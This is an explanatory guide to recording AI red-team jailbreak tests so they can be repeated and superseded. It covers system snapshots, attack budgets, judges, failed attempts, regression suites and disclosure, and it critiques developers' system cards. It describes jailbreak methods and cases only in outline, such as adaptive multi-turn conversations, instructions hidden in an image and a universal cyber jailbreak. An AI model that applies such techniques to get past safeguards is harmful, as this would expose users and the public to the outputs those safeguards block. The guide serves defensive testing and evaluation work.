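If the screen had succeeded on four systems, the budget would still have covered only two full retests. In that case, the insurer should retest the two systems that could do the most harm and restrict what the other two can do until it has the money to test them. Systems on which the screen had no successes go on the list for the next calendar test, when the team will have more time to adapt the method to each.

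## What to record so that a test can be repeated and superseded

The insurer's June team may include nobody who worked on the January test. Under the procedure in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), for example, a company dissolves its red team once management has approved a plan to fix the problems the team found. Later testers then depend on what the team wrote down. They need to run a new method under the old conditions and compare the results, so the record should include every detail needed for that comparison.

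### The system under attack

The first entry is a snapshot identifier, which gives the exact versions of the model, its standing instructions and its filters. Without it, a later team can't tell whether a new success comes from the new method or from a change in the system. A product name is not enough, because the same name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, warns that its figures for older models may differ from those given at launch because they may come from later versions of those models.

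Safeguard settings need a separate entry too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its standing instructions include safety guidance, than through the programming interface without such instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company launched the model with a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. Anyone who tests Opus 5.5 after Anthropic narrows that margin will face different safeguards, even though the model's name is the same.

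The team should also list any defence it switched off or relaxed for the test. Without that record, the system will look weaker than the one customers use. The Japanese guide says testers should have relaxed settings restored afterwards.

### The attacker, the goals and the budget

The entry should state the threat model and level of access, so that a later team can tell whether a new attack is better or its attacker simply had more access. It should also state whether the original team attacked the live product or a test copy, which may lack account monitoring.

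The goals are the exact requests the attacker tried to get answered. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Timm and colleagues tested the same model in the week of 29 June 2026 with their own 72 cyber requests and found no universal jailbreak. The two teams used different goals and methods, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the tests. Someone with both lists of requests and the institute's jailbreak could try the jailbreak on the 72 requests and find out whether the choice of goals explains the different results.

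The team needs to keep the attack code, its version and settings, and the name of any model that helped to write or score the attempts. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* records two changes between its rounds of testing. The attacker model was newer, and it also scored replies to steer the tree search, which a separate model had done before. The second change could not affect the persuasion attack, which involves no search, so the persuasion results are easier to compare across the rounds.

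If a report omits the budget, a later team with ten times the money may credit its new method with successes that the old one would also have had with that money. A success rate for single attempts is not enough on its own. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing within one attempt on requests for help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's card handles this better for multi-turn jailbreaks by plotting results against the number of attempts. The model passes at a budget of n only if it resists all n attempts, so a later team can compare its own result at the same budget.

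### Verdicts, replies and failures

The entry for the judge should include the rule for success as well as the judge's name. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A successful reply scored at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the checklist. They also published their instructions to the people who labelled replies by hand, so a team using a different judge can check that judge against the same standard.

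Recording raw outputs lets a later team apply a new judge to old replies. Franco kept every judge's verdict, which lets readers change the number of votes required, but adding or replacing a judge requires the replies. Franco had reason to replace some judges, because on an earlier panel of three, one judge confirmed 99 to 100% of the apparent successes, which in effect reduced the panel's rule to a single vote.

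Records of failed attacks are the easiest to lose. Without them, a later team can't calculate the success rate or tell whether its method is new to the system. Failed attacks may also be worth retrying. The Japanese guide warns that an attack that fails once may succeed later, and advises testers to decide in advance how many times to run each attack. But it recommends taking screenshots, and including examples of attacks and replies in the report, only when an attack succeeds. The failures may therefore survive only in the logs, which the company keeps for a period set by its own policy. The company should keep them for at least as long as the system is in use.

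A blank space is also ambiguous, so a company's own records should distinguish methods that were "not run" against a model from those with a measured rate of zero, as Franco does.

### Three ways to write up a finding

Microsoft's red team describes each finding under five headings, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explain:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the team is imitating.
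- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the broad stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the steps needed to reproduce it.
- **Weakness:** the fault that made the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that could follow.

In one case, the team examined whether a leading language model could run an automated voice scam. The actor was a scammer, and the tactics were gaining access to the model and evading its defences. The technique was a jailbreak, the weakness was insufficient safety training, and the possible impact included financial loss and identity theft. Where possible, the team matches its tactics and techniques to entries in public catalogues of attacks, which makes it easier to find similar earlier cases.

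The scheme helps explain why a finding matters and repeat the attack that worked. It is less useful for a retest, because it has no heading for the judge, the budget or the failed attempts. Microsoft's team tried a variety of techniques before it jailbroke a model by putting instructions in an image, but the published record lists only the one that worked. The team's internal files may be fuller, but a reader with only the published version couldn't tell which other methods would be new in a retest.

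*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report for people outside the company that built the system, intended to make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and prioritise. Such a report is well suited to repeating a successful attack, but it starts from a flaw that someone found. The insurer's January team found none and would have had nothing to file, even though its 400 failed attempts make the June result informative.

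The Japanese guide comes closer to a full test record because it calls for logs of the conditions and results as well as a report. It also says that testing should continue after release, periodically or as needed, and suggests that later tests could focus on particular attack methods of concern. However, the later use it gives for the records is to check repairs by reproducing the attacks that had succeeded. A company that wants to retest with new methods could follow the guide and also save a snapshot and keep the logs longer.

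### Amending an earlier result

When a new method succeeds, the old result remains true of the old method. The company should leave it in place and add the date and the method that superseded it. Deleting it would remove the evidence that single-message attacks failed, and rewriting it would hide what the first team missed. Someone with authority also has to review any safety claim that relied on the old result and decide whether to keep, narrow or withdraw it. This is much easier if each entry lists the claims that depend on it.

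Here is how the insurer might record its two tests. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2, retest of the system in Entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–16 January | 8–12 June |
| Snapshot | S-4: dated model version, instructions v7, filter rules v12 | S-4; supplier confirms no change to the model |
| Safeguards | Filters on; account monitoring off for test accounts | Same |
| Threat model and access | Customer with an ordinary account who sees only replies | Same |
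| Goals | Help with ten kinds of fake claim (list G-1) | Same |
| Method | Single messages under a pretext; static; file M-1 | Whole conversations; adaptive; program C-1, v1.0, attacker model named in its settings |
| Budget | 400 messages; three days' work | 50 conversations of up to 12 messages; five days' work |
| Judge and threshold | Claims investigator; success means advice a customer could use | Same person and rule |
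| Result | 0 of 400 | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Raw outputs | All messages and replies | All transcripts |
| Failed attacks | All 400, sorted by pretext | 41 conversations, sorted by approach |
| Claim that relies on it | Staff need not check the chatbot's replies | None |
| Status | Overtaken on 12 June by adaptive conversations (Entry 2); stands for single messages; **claim reopened** | Open; repair planned for July |

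This record lets a reader check whether the larger budget explains the June result. The June team sent up to 600 messages and the January team 400. Even if each message succeeded at January's 95% upper bound of 0.75%, 600 independent single messages would average only four or five successes, with about a 4% chance of nine or more. The change in method is therefore a much better explanation.

When the insurer adds its filter in July, the changed system gets a new snapshot number and a third entry. The claim should stay open until the June program has been given time to adapt to the new filter. A later retest that finds nothing also gets an entry, but it does not cancel the June finding.

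OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log that shows two ways of making corrections. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, it added a note to the original section and put the results from the new versions in an appendix. When it found that it had misconfigured some health tests, it replaced the figures in the main text. The log gives the reason but not the old figures, so someone who had quoted one could not tell from the log how far off it was. For a later change to two other models, OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which is equivalent to giving a changed system its own entry.

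### Turning successes into a regression suite

A company needs a stored set of attacks, known as a regression suite, for its regression tests. Timm and colleagues recommend turning jailbreaks found by red teams into reusable templates, so that the suite covers more than the original wording. For the insurer's nine successful conversations, the team should store the program as well as the transcripts, because a replayed transcript soon stops making sense if the updated chatbot answers the first question differently.

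Chance can make a new suite of attacks misleading. Suppose a team tries 200 attacks once each, and each has a 10% chance of working. About 20 succeed and go into the suite. If the team reruns those 20 on the unchanged system, only about two will succeed, and 90% of the weaknesses will seem to have been fixed. To avoid this, the team should run each successful attack several more times on the original system and record its success rate before adding it to the suite.

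Regression suites catch real problems. OpenAI uses one to check new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Tests of successive versions can also reveal a decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example from OpenAI's report on those models. OpenAI had observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

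But a suite contains only what earlier methods found. After January, the insurer's suite would have been empty, and every later version of its chatbot would have passed. A developer may also have trained the model on attacks like those in the suite. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half of its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. Even those attacks come from models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so a high score is weak evidence that a new model would resist a method that adapts to it. OpenAI therefore also ran new automated attacks on Astra.

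Test suites become less useful as models improve. OpenAI stopped reporting two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores on them. That is reasonable for a public report, but a company should keep running such tests privately if they cost little, since a later version of the model could still fail them.

### Retired models, dangerous details and shared weaknesses

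The insurer rents its model, so its snapshot contains the instructions and filter rules but only the name of the model. Once the supplier retires that model, the insurer can't run the old system again and has only the stored transcripts. The team should therefore use the notice period to try its newest methods on the outgoing and incoming models in the same week. The supplier can keep a private copy of the old model after it stops selling access, and could run an outside team's new method on it on request.

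Some attacks, and some of the replies they produce, are too dangerous to publish. Timm and colleagues published their overall results but withheld operational details. They offer the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. A company can divide its records in the same way, keeping the kind of attack and the numbers in the main entry and the prompts and replies in a locked file. It can also publish the file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that would almost certainly change if anyone edited them. Outsiders who are given the file years later could then check that it is still the original.

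Several developers may need to know about the same attack. Timm and colleagues sent their full report to frontier companies before releasing the public one, and Longpre and colleagues call for better infrastructure to distribute flaw reports to everyone affected. Whoever finds the attack has to choose a publication date that gives slower companies time to fix it without leaving users uninformed indefinitely. An early announcement by one company could also tip off people who want to attack the others.

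Disclosure can spoil the test as well, because a developer that receives the exact prompts may block only those. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but outsiders then can't inspect them. A red team could disclose enough examples for a repair and hold back others to test it. The record should list what each developer received and when. Otherwise, a later team can't tell whether a lower success rate reflects a general repair or a block on wording the developer had already seen.

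### What two system cards let outsiders repeat

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra explains the jailbreak tests fairly well. It describes the fixed and adaptive attacks, gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set, and warns against comparing scores with those in earlier cards because OpenAI's policies, judges and data change. It also says that OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards used in the product.

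An outsider still could not repeat the tests. The jailbreak section does not include the prompts, and the adaptive attackers came from OpenAI's internal exercises. Even with the prompts, an outsider would be testing a different system, because ordinary users reach Astra only with the product's safeguards in place.

This also makes improvements hard to check. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card, OpenAI says it expects older models to do worse on its fixed set of attacks because it designed them to break earlier models. If the cyber tests used similar attacks, the gap probably overstates Astra's advantage against an attacker who adapts to each model.

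In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". An outsider would need to know what counts as critical to challenge that claim. To judge how strong the claim is, they would also need to know how many attempts Anthropic and its testers made. Anthropic also reports in the summary that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in tests of coding and computer use. It ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so an outsider could not recreate them by attacking the live product.

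Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap. Gray Swan (2026) notes that much of the leading companies' safety data remains private. It says it pays for its own public tests and keeps editorial control over the findings, but it also sells private evaluations to AI companies, so it has commercial ties to some of the developers it rates. Its tracker lets readers compare models under the same attacks, but it can't show whether a developer's own tests were sound.

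Developers could make their cards much more useful without publishing any attacks. For each test, they could give the dated model version, the number of attempts, the judge's rule and the kinds of attack that failed. They could then let a government institute with access to the locked files test the preserved system with new methods.
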